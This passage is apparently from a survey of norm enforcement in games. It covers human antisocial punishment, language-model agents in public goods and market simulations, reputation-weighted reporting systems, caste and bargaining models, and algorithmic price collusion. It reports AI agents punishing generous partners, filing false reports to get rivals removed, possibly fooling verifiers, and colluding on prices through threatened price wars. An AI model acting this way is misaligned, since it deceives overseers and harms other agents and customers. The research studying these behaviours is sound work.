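
The option to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. The more antisocial punishment a city had, the less its students contributed when they could punish (rank correlation −0.90).

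Antisocial punishment does so much damage because it weakens the incentive to contribute that punishing free riders creates. A player who contributes all 20 tokens gives up a net 12, and each punishment point received takes away 3. Contributing is therefore the better choice only if free riders receive over 4 points more than contributors do. If free riders receive 6 points and contributors none, free riders lose 18 tokens and contributors lose 12. But if contributors receive 3 points, they lose 21 tokens in total, so free riding is the better choice even though free riders still receive twice as much punishment.

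The students' behaviour fits this explanation. In cities with more antisocial punishment, low contributors raised their contributions less after others punished them.

Revenge was probably one motive. Players could not see who had punished them, but a free rider could guess it was someone who had contributed more. Across all the cities, students who had received more punishment in one round gave more antisocial punishment in the next. Herrmann and colleagues suggest other motives too. Some players may have wanted to finish ahead of the others, since each point took three times as much from the target as from the punisher. Others may have resented generous players for making them look bad, or hoped to push contributions even higher.

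Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weak rule of law and in countries where people more readily excused tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. These are only correlations. Participants in the cities that later spent most on antisocial punishment had already contributed less in the first round, before anyone had experienced punishment. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* cautions that low cooperation could be a cause or a result of antisocial punishment. In its own experiment, which varied how many players cooperated, more cooperation led to more antisocial punishment, the reverse of the pattern across cities.

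Punishment also seems to work better in some societies than in others. The review *Punishment* cites a meta-analysis of 18 societies in which the option to punish increased cooperation more where people were wealthier and trusted one another more. The meta-analysis also found signs that researchers were more likely to publish positive results, so the usual estimates of punishment's effect may be too high.

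The effect of punishment also depends on the structure of the game. Fatas and Mateu (2015, *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*) ran two versions in Southern Europe, where earlier experiments had found a lot of antisocial punishment. In the standard game, antisocial punishment again damaged cooperation. In the other, the lowest contribution determined what the whole group received, and the option to punish raised both contributions and welfare. Players who held back in that version also reduced their own benefit, so there was less temptation for punishment to counteract.

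Antisocial punishment also explains why people in the noisy conditions of *The cost of noise* spent more on punishing but cooperated no more.

### Language models in the same game

Teo ran Herrmann and colleagues' game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The option to punish lowered final-round contributions for all six models, whereas Teo estimates that it raises people's contributions in that round by about 12 tokens.

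| Model size | Final contribution without punishment | With punishment | Change | Targeting slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

The targeting slope measures how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed. It was clearly positive for the 1.5B, 7B and 14B models, so they punished high contributors more than low ones. The 32B model punished low contributors more.

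Revenge does not explain these choices. How much punishment an agent received in one round had almost no correlation with how much it gave in the next. The 1.5B and 14B models also targeted high contributors in the very first round, when there was nothing to avenge. The 7B model targeted low contributors at first and switched to high contributors only later.

Bad targeting does not fully explain the lower contributions. They fell most for the 3B model, which showed no preference for either kind of target, and they fell slightly even for the 32B model, which mostly punished the right agents. Part of the contrast with people may arise because people's contributions decline from round to round without punishment, and punishment can stop that decline. The models' contributions stayed level or rose without punishment.

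Teo also tried calling the punishment a deduction, a fee or points. The label sometimes made a large difference. For example, the 14B model's final contribution was 10.7 tokens with "punishment" and 5.9 with "points". But harsher words did not consistently raise or lower contributions.

These results are preliminary, since they come from one author's working draft and one family of models from 2024. The targeting slopes changed substantially with the wording, and the software counted any reply it could not read as no punishment. The figure of 12 tokens is also too favorable to people, since punishment made no significant difference in five of Herrmann and colleagues' cities.

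Models from other families show a similar pattern. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran almost the same game with open models including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and the newer Qwen3. The option to punish significantly lowered final contributions for four of the nine models with enough data, in one case by 53% of what an agent had to spend. Contributions fell more among models that spent more on punishment. Two Qwen3 models never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change. However, some models already contributed nearly everything without punishment, leaving little room for an increase. It is also unclear from the link between spending and contributions which agents the models punished.

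Language models can identify an obvious offender. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025), GPT-4o agents watched a player keep all of a $10 endowment instead of sharing it. Each agent could pay $2 to take $6 from that player, and every agent without an assigned personality did so. But the player was always selfish, so the experiment didn't test whether agents would punish a generous player by mistake.

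### Choosing a group with sanctions

Agents that can choose their group might avoid one where others could punish them unfairly. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the choice that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had given people. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group with sanctions or one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to give another agent 1 token or take 3 from it. The table counts any agent that contributed 5 tokens or fewer as a free rider.

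| Players | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 | Almost none by the end |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

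People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. A misdirected reward does little harm here because it only moves a token from one agent to another, whereas a punishment destroys 4 tokens whichever agent receives it.

An agent earned 40 tokens a round if nobody contributed and 52 if everyone contributed everything. At GPT-4o mini's reported average contribution, agents should have earned about 48.9 tokens, but they averaged 41.4, so punishment must have destroyed about 7.5 tokens per agent each round. None of these agents were free riders, so all of that punishment hit agents that had contributed more than 5 tokens. Some of them may still have contributed less than their punishers, in which case punishing them was not antisocial. With o3-mini on its high reasoning setting, agents averaged only 37 tokens, less than if they had neither contributed nor punished.

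Models trained to reason at length before answering generally cooperated less. The o1-mini agents drifted towards contributing nothing, often explaining that this maximised their own payoff. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not automatically make models more cooperative. However, they ran the experiments in early 2025 and tested o1-preview and the high setting of o3-mini only once each. Bin Tareaf's newer experiments do not settle whether the pattern still holds, because Bin Tareaf switched off Qwen3's optional reasoning and completed only one public goods run with a reasoning-trained model.

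DeepSeek-V3 agents hardly ever punished when they could give rewards instead, but they fared badly in a market that offered only punishment. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) simulated a market in which 18 agents each produced one good, needed two others and could cheat their trading partners. Ng and Shen told the agents to care only about their own utility and gradually added others programmed to cheat. Over 200 rounds, the ordinary agents earned an average of 685 points each when they could pay to punish, compared with 1,209 when they could only communicate.

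Ng and Shen attribute the low earnings to agents leaving the punishing to others. But if nobody had punished, the agents should have earned about as much as those that could only communicate. In the first 50 rounds, before any programmed cheaters arrived, they already earned only 189 points, compared with 318 for the communication-only agents. The ordinary agents may therefore have been punishing one another, or trading less because they feared punishment. The researchers ran each version only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

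### False reports

Agents in these games punished one another directly. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied groups in which agents instead report one another to a central system, which can permanently remove an agent. They created three competitive environments, each with a written set of norms.

| Environment | What agents do | What earns reward | Basis of the norms |
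|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Write posts that advertise a product | Votes from 64 simulated users | Meta's advertising policies |
| Chatbots | Answer the same request as a rival | Winning a vote among five simulated users | OpenAI's usage policies and terms |
| Fishery | Catch fish from a shared lake | Each fish caught | A United Nations code on responsible fishing |

Half of the agents in each simulation were "good" and half were "bad". In one version, the researchers trained the bad agents on harmful advice and insecure computer code, which had nothing to do with the three environments. In the others, they gave the bad agents instructions that ranged from competing aggressively to deliberately misusing the reports. All the agents received the norms, and a language model, GPT-5 mini, later judged which of them had broken one.

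At first, the system removed any agent that another agent reported. The bad agents with the unrelated training broke more norms than the good ones, as expected. In the social media and chatbot environments, they also filed many false reports, though nobody had trained them to, and the system removed compliant agents almost as fast as violators. Some of these bad agents, but none of the good ones, wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor.

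In the fishery, the same kind of bad agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt think the incentives explain the difference. A marketing agent gains when any rival is removed, honest or not, but a fishing agent gains most when the rival removed is one that takes too many fish. When the researchers told bad agents to win at all costs, false reports were common in the fishery too, and the system removed most of the agents within three rounds.

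The results were similar with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B in place of a Qwen3 model. Agents with more competitors did not file more false reports.

### Scoring the reporters

One remedy is to check each report before acting on it. In Ye and Steinhardt's second system, Checked, a very small language model reads the norms, the reporter's reason and the accused agent's last three rounds of actions. The system removes the accused only if the model finds a clear violation. Checked did better than the original system in almost every test and never did worse. But every report requires a check, and a false reporter can try again in the next round.

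A third system, Backfire, removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report. This stops persistent false reporting, but it also removes honest agents that make a single mistake or whose accurate report the verifier rejects.

The fourth system, RepVote, keeps a reliability score for every agent:

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

Here v is the number of the agent's reports that the verifier has accepted and f is the number it has rejected. An agent with no record starts at 2/3, as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one. The system uses the score as follows:

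1. When an agent files a report, the system adds the reporter's score to a suspicion total for the accused.
2. Once that total reaches 2/3, the verifier checks the accused. One report from a new agent is enough.
3. If the verifier finds a violation, the system removes the accused.
4. The system then updates the score of every agent whose report contributed to the total, and resets the total to zero.

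Agents with a record of false reports therefore have less influence. But an agent can protect its score by mixing false reports with valid ones. As long as fewer than a third of its reports are false, its score stays above 2/3 in the long run, and each of its reports can still trigger a check.

The fifth system, EscRepVote, makes each false report count for more than the last:

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f))

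The first false report adds 3 to the denominator, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. The table shows what happens to an agent that has filed only false reports and how many valid reports it would then need to return to 2/3.

| False reports | RepVote score | EscRepVote score | Valid reports needed, RepVote | Valid reports needed, EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
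| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 6 | 36 |

After three false reports, an agent acting alone would have to report the same target seven times to trigger a check under EscRepVote, compared with twice under RepVote.

Counting every false report as three would also discourage mixing false reports with valid ones, but an agent could still keep its score above 2/3 if fewer than one in seven of its reports were false. Under EscRepVote, an agent cannot sustain any constant share of false reports, because the penalty grows faster than the credit from valid ones. Over 300 reports, an agent that never lets its score fall below 2/3 can include 100 false ones under RepVote, 42 with the fixed triple penalty and 9 under EscRepVote.

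### How well the scores worked

Ye and Steinhardt compared how quickly each system removed violators with how quickly it removed compliant agents. A ratio of 1 means the system did no better than random removal, and higher is better. They tested four kinds of bad agent in each environment and ran every combination eight times. The table shows two of the four kinds.

| Environment and bad agents | Remove all reported | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
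|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, unrelated training | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Chatbots, unrelated training | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Fishery, unrelated training | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Social media, told to compete aggressively | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Chatbots, told to compete aggressively | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Fishery, told to compete aggressively | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |

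EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, and its lowest result was 1.77. It also needed less checking than Checked in eight of them. Backfire was best when the researchers explicitly told bad agents to misuse the reports, because those agents filed many false reports and the system removed them for it. It reached 6.83 against such agents in the chatbot environment, but its 0.72 against the chatbot agents with unrelated training was the worst result of all. A designer who doesn't know what kind of bad agents to expect would be safer with EscRepVote.

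Small differences between the systems may be due to chance. In a separate test with four runs per combination, EscRepVote scored 3.40 against the social media agents with unrelated training, compared with 2.76 in the main test. That test also compared penalty multipliers of 1, 3, 5 and 7. The default of 3 was best in six of nine combinations, but the results rose and fell with no clear pattern as the multiplier increased.

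### Where the scores could fail

The growing penalty also affects honest agents that sometimes make mistakes. Suppose the verifier rejects one in ten of an honest agent's reports. The agent's score drops below 2/3 after about 20 reports and to 0.36 after 100. This hardly matters in a simulation of 15 rounds, but a platform that ran for years could ignore its most active honest reporters. The platform could let old mistakes expire, but that would also help dishonest reporters.

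An agent with a low score could return under a new name and start again at 2/3. This couldn't happen in these simulations because no agents joined after the start. Ye and Steinhardt also acknowledge that a sophisticated agent might learn to fool the verifier, and that their mathematical results assume agents don't adapt their reporting to their current score.

The scores probably worked more by filtering out false reports than by discouraging them, because agents saw a list of those removed after each round but not whose reports the verifier had rejected. Stronger deterrents can also discourage honest reports. In one version of Ng and Shen's market, agents lost 1 point for filing a complaint and another 2 if it was false. Ordinary agents earned 852 points, again well below the 1,209 they earned with communication alone. Ng and Shen think the fee and the risk of a fine kept agents from complaining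 about real cheaters. Under EscRepVote, a mistaken reporter loses influence but no reward, so an honest agent has less reason to stay silent.

Removing every violator and no one else might still not make anyone better off. In the social media environment, users cast at most 64 votes a round no matter how many agents remain, so removing an agent mostly shifts its votes to others. The main benefit would be that people saw fewer deceptive ads, but the removal results do not measure this.

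The researchers also supplied both the norms and the judge of violations, so they tested whether a system could enforce given norms accurately, not whether those norms were good. The reliability score would work just as well for a pointless rule. If a platform banned posts that mentioned the colour blue, agents that reliably reported such posts would gain influence, and the system would remove harmless advertisers.

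## Norms that serve some agents at the expense of others

Some norms place most of their burden on one class of agents within the group, and others place it on people outside. Agents can reliably enforce either kind, and may benefit from doing so. By contrast, a platform's ban on posts mentioning the colour blue would restrict all its advertisers equally.

### The caste model

In *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (1976), the economist George Akerlof explained how a caste system could survive among people who cared only about their own interests. The argument has four steps:

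1. A caste code reserves certain kinds of work for certain castes, and anyone who breaks it becomes an outcast.
2. Anyone who deals with an outcast becomes an outcast too.
3. An employer might profit by giving a capable low-caste worker a job reserved for others, but customers would stay away to avoid becoming outcasts themselves.
4. Everyone expects the others to behave like this, so even people who dislike the code obey it.

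Suppose ten agents trade in pairs, and each gains 1 point a round from every partner, or 9 points in total. Now a caste rule forbids trade with two of the agents, which carry a visible mark, and the unmarked agents stop trading with anyone who breaks the rule or keeps trading with a rule-breaker. Each unmarked agent now gains 7 points, and each marked agent gains 1 from trading with the other. An unmarked agent that traded with the marked pair would gain 2 points from them and lose the 7 it gets from everyone else. If a second unmarked agent kept trading with the first, it would have three partners (the first agent and the marked pair) instead of six. All ten agents are worse off under the rule, but none of them can gain by breaking it alone.

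The rule might also benefit the agents that enforce it. If the marked agents had to do unpleasant work worth an extra 3 points to each of the other eight agents, those eight would earn 10 points each, more than they would earn without the rule. The group's total would still fall from 90 points to 82.

Basu (1986), in *One Kind of Power*, reduced the logic to one inequality. Obeying is the better choice if

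n − k − d < 0

where n is what a person gains by disobeying, k is any direct punishment and d is the loss from being ostracised. In the first version of the ten-agent example, n is 2, k is 0 and d is 7. Nobody has to fine anyone, because the threat of losing every trading partner is enough.

Basu's own example is an unpopular king who takes one unit of goods from each person. People count as disloyal if they refuse to pay or if they trade with someone disloyal. Suppose four people each have 5 units of a different good, and each person's welfare is the product of the amounts of the four goods they consume. If everyone pays, each person has 1 unit of every good, and welfare is 1. If nobody paid, each would have 1.25 units of every good, and welfare would be 1.25⁴, or about 2.4. But someone who refuses alone has nobody to trade with, so they consume none of the other three goods and their welfare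 is 0. Basu points out that the king could be harmless or even imaginary, since people obey out of fear of one another.

Obedience is therefore weak evidence of what people want. Basu adds an outer province whose inhabitants trade only among themselves, and shows that they can refuse to pay while people in the inner province go on paying. The two groups differ only in whom they need to trade with, so the outer province looks brave and the inner one servile even if their inhabitants feel the same about the king.

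Akerlof also showed that a large enough coalition could escape the caste code. In the ten-agent example, seven of the eight unmarked agents would have to start trading with the marked pair at the same time for each of the seven to gain. Basu suggests that people might treat any attempt to organise such a coalition as another form of disloyalty.

Social divisions can also persist because they support cooperation within groups. In Choy's *Constructing Social Division to Support Cooperation* (2016), people who deal with other groups can sustain less cooperation with members of their own, and the model produces a hierarchy between groups without assuming one. If AI agents settled into a similar pattern, the record of their sanctions might be empty because no agent would break the rule separating the groups.

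### Unequal shares from meaningless labels

Akerlof starts with a caste code already in place. *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) examines how a class system could arise among agents that start without one. In the simulation, pairs of agents divide a pie. Each agent demands 30%, 50% or 70%, and both get nothing if their demands total more than 100%.

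| Own demand | Other demands 30% | Other demands 50% | Other demands 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 70% | 70 | 0 | 0 |

Every agent carries a dark or light tag that doesn't affect its abilities. It remembers what its recent partners with each tag demanded, and usually makes the demand that would have earned it the most against them. The rest of the time, it picks a demand at random.

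In one run with 50 dark-tagged and 50 light-tagged agents, a class system emerged after 225 periods, with each agent playing about once per period. Agents with the same tag split the pie equally, but when a dark agent met a light one, the dark agent usually demanded 70% and the light agent 30%. Both demands were sensible responses to experience. A light agent does better by demanding 30% than 50% if more than 40% of the dark agents it remembers demanded 70%. A dark agent does better by demanding 70% than 50% if more than 71% of the light agents it remembers demanded 30%.

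The total reward doesn't reveal the inequality in this arrangement, because it is the same as if everyone split equally. A dark agent averages about 60% of a pie per game and a light agent about 40%, so the overall average is still 50%. In another run, the light agents also failed to agree among themselves and lost much of the pie because their demands clashed. Axtell and colleagues describe the result as a divided underclass under a unified elite.

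Equal division is more stable in the very long run, but the class system can last almost indefinitely. Axtell and colleagues found the change to equal division too rare to study systematically, even with only 20 agents and short memories. *Persistence of discrimination* (2017) cites similar results for agents that bargain only with their neighbours on a grid, where different norms sometimes hold in different areas.

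These agents cannot punish, but a failed bargain has much the same effect, because a light agent that demands half from an aggressive dark agent gets nothing. Punishment would make matters worse. If aggressive dark agents also fined light agents 50 points for demanding half, a light agent would do better to give in once 20% of dark agents were aggressive, instead of 40%.

### How a minority learns to accept less

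A group's size can affect which side gives in. In *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor explains that members of a minority meet members of the majority far more often than the reverse, so they learn sooner how to deal with them. If a population of 100 has a minority of 10 and agents meet at random, a minority agent needs about 22 games to play against majority agents 20 times, while a majority agent needs about 198 to play against minority agents 20 times.

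Early on, majority agents have met few minority agents, so their demands when they meet one are close to random. If the possible demands are 40%, 50% and 60%, a minority agent facing random demands gets an average of 40% by demanding 40%, 33% by demanding 50% and 20% by demanding 60%. It quickly learns to demand 40%. By the time majority agents have met enough minority agents to learn from the encounters, demanding 60% works best for them.

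This mechanism does not always hurt the minority. When agents can demand 30%, 50% or 70%, asking for half earns slightly more on average against random partners than asking for 30% (33 versus 30). The minority then learns to ask for half, and the majority's best response is to ask for half too.

Evolutionary game theorists call the advantage of adapting slowly the Red King effect. *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) describes another source of this effect in a model of how researchers share credit. Senior authors who are expected to contribute more lose more when a collaboration fails, so they face stronger pressure to adapt, which can favour norms that benefit their junior co-authors. Similarly, a company that updated its AI agents more often than its rivals could end up with a smaller share because its agents would adapt faster.

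Copying successful agents can also spread discrimination. *Imitating the winner leads to discrimination in spatial prisoner's dilemma model* (2017) simulates agents that discriminated between arbitrary labels and cooperated less as a result. A discriminatory strategy makes some of its followers rich and others poor, but it still spreads when agents strongly prefer to copy the rich. Some agents may then adopt a strategy that works against agents with their own label.

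### Discrimination among learning agents

*Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) tested whether reinforcement learners would judge partners by colour when they could judge them by behaviour. Six agents, each purple or teal, raced across a river in two-seat boats to reach apples. Some paddled properly, while others flailed, which slowed the boat and penalised a partner that was paddling. Each agent also wore a unique badge, so a learner could recognise individuals and remember how they rowed.

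The researchers trained each learner among 20 agents with fixed, pre-programmed behaviour. Half of these agents were good partners, but the link between colour and behaviour varied between communities. In the most biased communities, all the good partners had the same colour. The researchers then placed the learner among unfamiliar agents whose colour was unrelated to how they rowed.

To measure discrimination, they counted how often the learner shared a boat with each kind of partner:

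D = |P_pc − P_tc| + |P_pd − P_td| − |P_pc − P_pd| − |P_tc − P_td|

The subscripts p and t stand for purple and teal, and c and d for cooperators and defectors, so P_pc is the number of times the learner rowed with a purple cooperator. D is positive if the learner chose more by colour than by behaviour. Random choice usually gives a D between −10 and 10, and choosing entirely by colour gives a D between 28 and 48.

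| Learner | Races | D in first race | D in last race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| Without memory | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| With memory | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| With memory | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

By the last race, learners with memory were discriminating less, and those without it were discriminating more. The more biased the community a learner had trained in, the more it discriminated. Even the most capable learners, with memory and eight races to use it, did not reliably learn to ignore colour.

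Discrimination also lowered the learners' own scores. In the researchers' mathematical model, where half of the agents of the preferred colour cooperate and a good race is worth 3 points, an agent that keeps choosing by colour earns 12 points over eight races. It would earn 21 by dropping partners that defected, and 22.5 by also watching how everyone else rowed. The learners behaved most like the agent that earns 12. However, colour had been a useful guide in the biased communities, and the learners could not retrain when that changed. The test therefore measured how well a habit transfers to a new setting more than whether agents would keep discriminating when it lowers their scores.

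A learner may also never collect the evidence that would correct its mistake. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) models employers who learn about workers from past hiring. Early data can, by chance, lead them to underestimate minority workers. They then hire fewer of these workers and learn less about them, so the mistake can persist indefinitely and employers miss out on good workers.

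Rewards for joint work can create a similar trap. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes a model by Onuchic and Ray in which an observer assumes one partner contributes more to joint projects and gives that partner more credit. The other partner then saves its best ideas for solo work, which makes the assumption correct.

The boat-race agents could avoid a partner but not punish one. If they had been able to punish and had earned Vinitsky and colleagues' bonus for punishing what the group punishes, they could have learned to punish agents for a permanent colour. A few chance hits on teal agents might have taught every agent's classifier that the group disapproved of teal. Teal agents could then have done nothing to avoid punishment, whereas an agent punished for planting red can switch to blue.

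### Price wars between pricing agents

Pricing agents can keep prices high by punishing any shop that lowers them. Suppose two shops buy an item for 4 and sell it at a whole-number price. Customers buy from the shop with the lower price, P, and buy 160 − 10P items a week. If the prices are equal, the shops split the sales. At a price of 10, each shop makes a profit of 180 a week. At 5, each makes 55, and neither can gain by changing its price alone, so 5 is the competitive price.

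A shop that cuts its price from 10 to 9 takes all the customers and makes 350 that week. If its rival then charges 5 for two weeks before both return to 10, the shop can do no better than match that price and make 55 a week. It makes 460 over the three weeks, instead of the 540 it would have made by staying at 10. A one-week price war would not deter the cut, because the shop would make 405 over two weeks instead of 360.

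In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello were the first to show clearly that learning agents could discover such a strategy. Their agents used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much each action will earn in each situation. The agents repeatedly set prices for competing products and remembered the prices from the previous round. They could not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to collude.

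Calvano and colleagues measured the result by how much of the possible extra profit the agents captured:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the agents' average profit, π_N is the profit under competition and π_M is the profit if they set prices together as a monopoly. In the two-shop example, a profit of 155 each would give a Δ of 0.8. Pairs of agents typically captured 70% to 90% of the extra profit. In the main version of the experiment, groups of three captured 64% and groups of four captured 56%.

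The researchers then forced one trained agent to cut its price for a single round. The other agent cut its own price in response, and over the next several rounds both prices climbed back to their earlier levels. The cut usually left the first agent with less profit overall.

These agents needed very many rounds to learn. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that this makes them less practical for real shops, and that competitors might exploit them. Language-model agents need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer told GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit in a similar market. Within 300 rounds, the agents settled on prices well above the competitive level, although their instructions never mentioned collusion. Prices were higher when the agents were warned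 against undermining profitability than when they were told that lower prices usually increase sales.

Language-model agents can also avoid competing without all setting the same high price. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which agents selling several products divided the market between them, and 2026 work by Affonso on platforms and sellers that separately learned to exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents.

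Most experiments of this kind use identical or nearly identical agents, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out, whereas real companies use different models, instructions and data. Differences in patience alone could affect whether a price war deters a shop. In the two-shop example, a two-week price war deters a shop only if it values next week's profit at least 77% as much as this week's. Deterring a shop that values it 70% as much would take a three-week war, and no price war at a price of 5, however long, would deter one that values it less than 58% as much.

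Some evidence comes from real markets. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it.

### Punishment or incomplete learning

High prices do not prove that agents are punishing one another. A Q-learning agent usually updates its estimate only for the price it has just charged. Suppose one agent tried a price of 9 while its rival was charging 5, and sold nothing. If both later settle on 10 and stop experimenting, the agent may still have a low estimate for 9, although that price would now earn 350. The price stays high because neither agent has learned that a cut would be more profitable.

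John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found support for this explanation in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022). Their agents did not track past prices, so they could not respond to a price cut with a price war. They still reached high prices when they learned only from the prices they had charged. When they also worked out what other prices would have earned, their prices came much closer to the competitive level.

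After a forced price cut, Calvano and colleagues' agents started a temporary price war and then returned to the old price. This is good evidence that they had not merely failed to find a better price, since such agents would have no reason to respond this way. Their profits also fell towards the competitive level when they gave little weight to future rounds, as expected if the threat of later losses was holding prices up. Some agents probably keep prices high because of this threat and others because they have failed to find a better price, and only tests of how an agent responds to a price cut can distinguish the two explanations.

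Language-model agents also write text while choosing a price, which may help explain their choice. Fish and colleagues found that concern about price wars contributed to the high prices. Such text can be misleading about a model's reasons, so changing the rival's price and watching the response is still the better test.

Customers pay the same high price whether agents have only failed to explore enough or a credible threat of punishment sustains the price, but the remedy differs. Better learning should lower prices in the first case. In the second, better learners may maintain high prices more reliably.

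### How the verdict changes with the group

The shops' price norm is a success if measured by the agents' collective return. Together the shops make 360 a week at the high price of 10 and 110 at the competitive price of 5. But customers also gain when they pay less than the most they would have paid. Given the demand in the example, these gains are worth 180 a week at the high price and 605 at the competitive one. Each week of the price war that sustains the norm therefore leaves the shops 250 worse off and customers 425 better off than a week in which the shops obey it.

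The norm is harmful once the customers are counted, but counting still more people could reverse the result again. Suppose the factory that makes the items pollutes a nearby town, doing 5 points of damage per item. The shops sell 60 items a week at the high price and 110 at the low one, so the high price spares the town 250 points of damage a week.

| Who counts | Total when both charge 10 | Total when both charge 5 | Effect of the high-price norm |
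|---|---|---|---|
| The two shops | 360 | 110 | Beneficial |
| Shops and customers | 540 | 715 | Harmful |
| Shops, customers and the town | 240 | 165 | Beneficial |

The agents behave identically in all three rows, so whether their norm is "aligned with group welfare" depends on which group is meant. It can also depend on which members of a group are counted. In the version of the caste example where the marked agents do unpleasant work, the rule raises the total reward of the eight agents that enforce it from 72 points to 80, but lowers the total for all ten.

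Counting everyone affected is reasonable but hard to do. The designers of a pricing agent know its profits precisely, know roughly what customers gain, and may know nothing about the town.

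## Why a harmful norm can outlast its support

Some harmful norms last because they benefit the agents that enforce them, as high prices benefit shops. Others last even though nearly everyone who enforces them would be better off without them. Members may know this but keep enforcing the norm because stopping alone would leave them worse off. They may also wrongly believe that the others approve of the norm, or not know how well an alternative would work.

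### Nobody gains by stopping alone

In the group that must walk around the field before eating, an agent that skips the walk alone loses 2.5 points, even if all ten agents strongly dislike it. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, gives a similar explanation for why footbinding lasted so long in China. Parents began binding their daughters' feet at about six to eight years old, and perhaps one girl in ten died from it. But families expected a respectable bride to have bound feet, so parents who spared their daughter risked leaving her unmarried. Some followed the practice even though they thought it useless. The Manchu rulers tried and failed to abolish it in 1665 and again in 1847.

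Mackie compares this to traffic. Sweden moved from driving on the left to the right in 1967 by having everyone switch at the same hour. In Pakistan, where people drive on the left, a local religious party told the pious to drive on the right. It withdrew the order within two weeks, after several serious accidents.

### Misread views and untested alternatives

Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately reject a norm, but each thinks that most of the others accept it. For example, *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) cites research showing that white Americans in the late 1960s greatly overestimated other whites' support for segregation.

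Silence alone can create this false impression. Lütz and Wardil (2024), in *The Evolution of Pluralistic Ignorance*, model groups that start out silent, like a class after a confusing lecture. Each member in turn either follows its own wish or copies the others. A member that copies will speak with probability

(n / G)^(1 − γ)

where n is the number who have already spoken, G is the size of the group and γ, between 0 and 1, is the influence of the first few speakers. In a group of 20, a single speaker persuades a copier to speak 22% of the time if γ is 0.5, and 74% of the time if it is 0.9. But each new group starts in silence, so people who spoke up in the last one have to overcome the same impression again. If members copy one another too often, hardly anyone speaks first, and in the model they all eventually lose the wish to speak.

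When almost everyone follows a norm, people can also lack evidence against it. Many Chinese families believed that footbinding was good for a girl's health and fertility. In the rural district of Tinghsien, 99% of women had bound feet in 1889, so families there had little chance to see that natural feet did no harm.

Reinforcement learners have the same problem, because they learn mainly from what they try. Suppose each of the ten agents forgets to walk around the field in one round out of twenty. All ten forget at once only about once in 10 trillion rounds, so they never learn how they would do without the rule. Each agent learns only that skipping the walk leads to fines. The berry-eating agents also had frozen classifiers, which could not register later changes in what the group punished.

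### The Emperor's Dilemma

Centola and colleagues asked how a norm that almost everyone rejects could take hold. They named their model after Hans Christian Andersen's story of an emperor whose subjects praise his non-existent clothes for fear of looking stupid. They suggest that people who comply only because of pressure worry that others will notice, so to seem sincere they criticise those who don't comply, which is called false enforcement.

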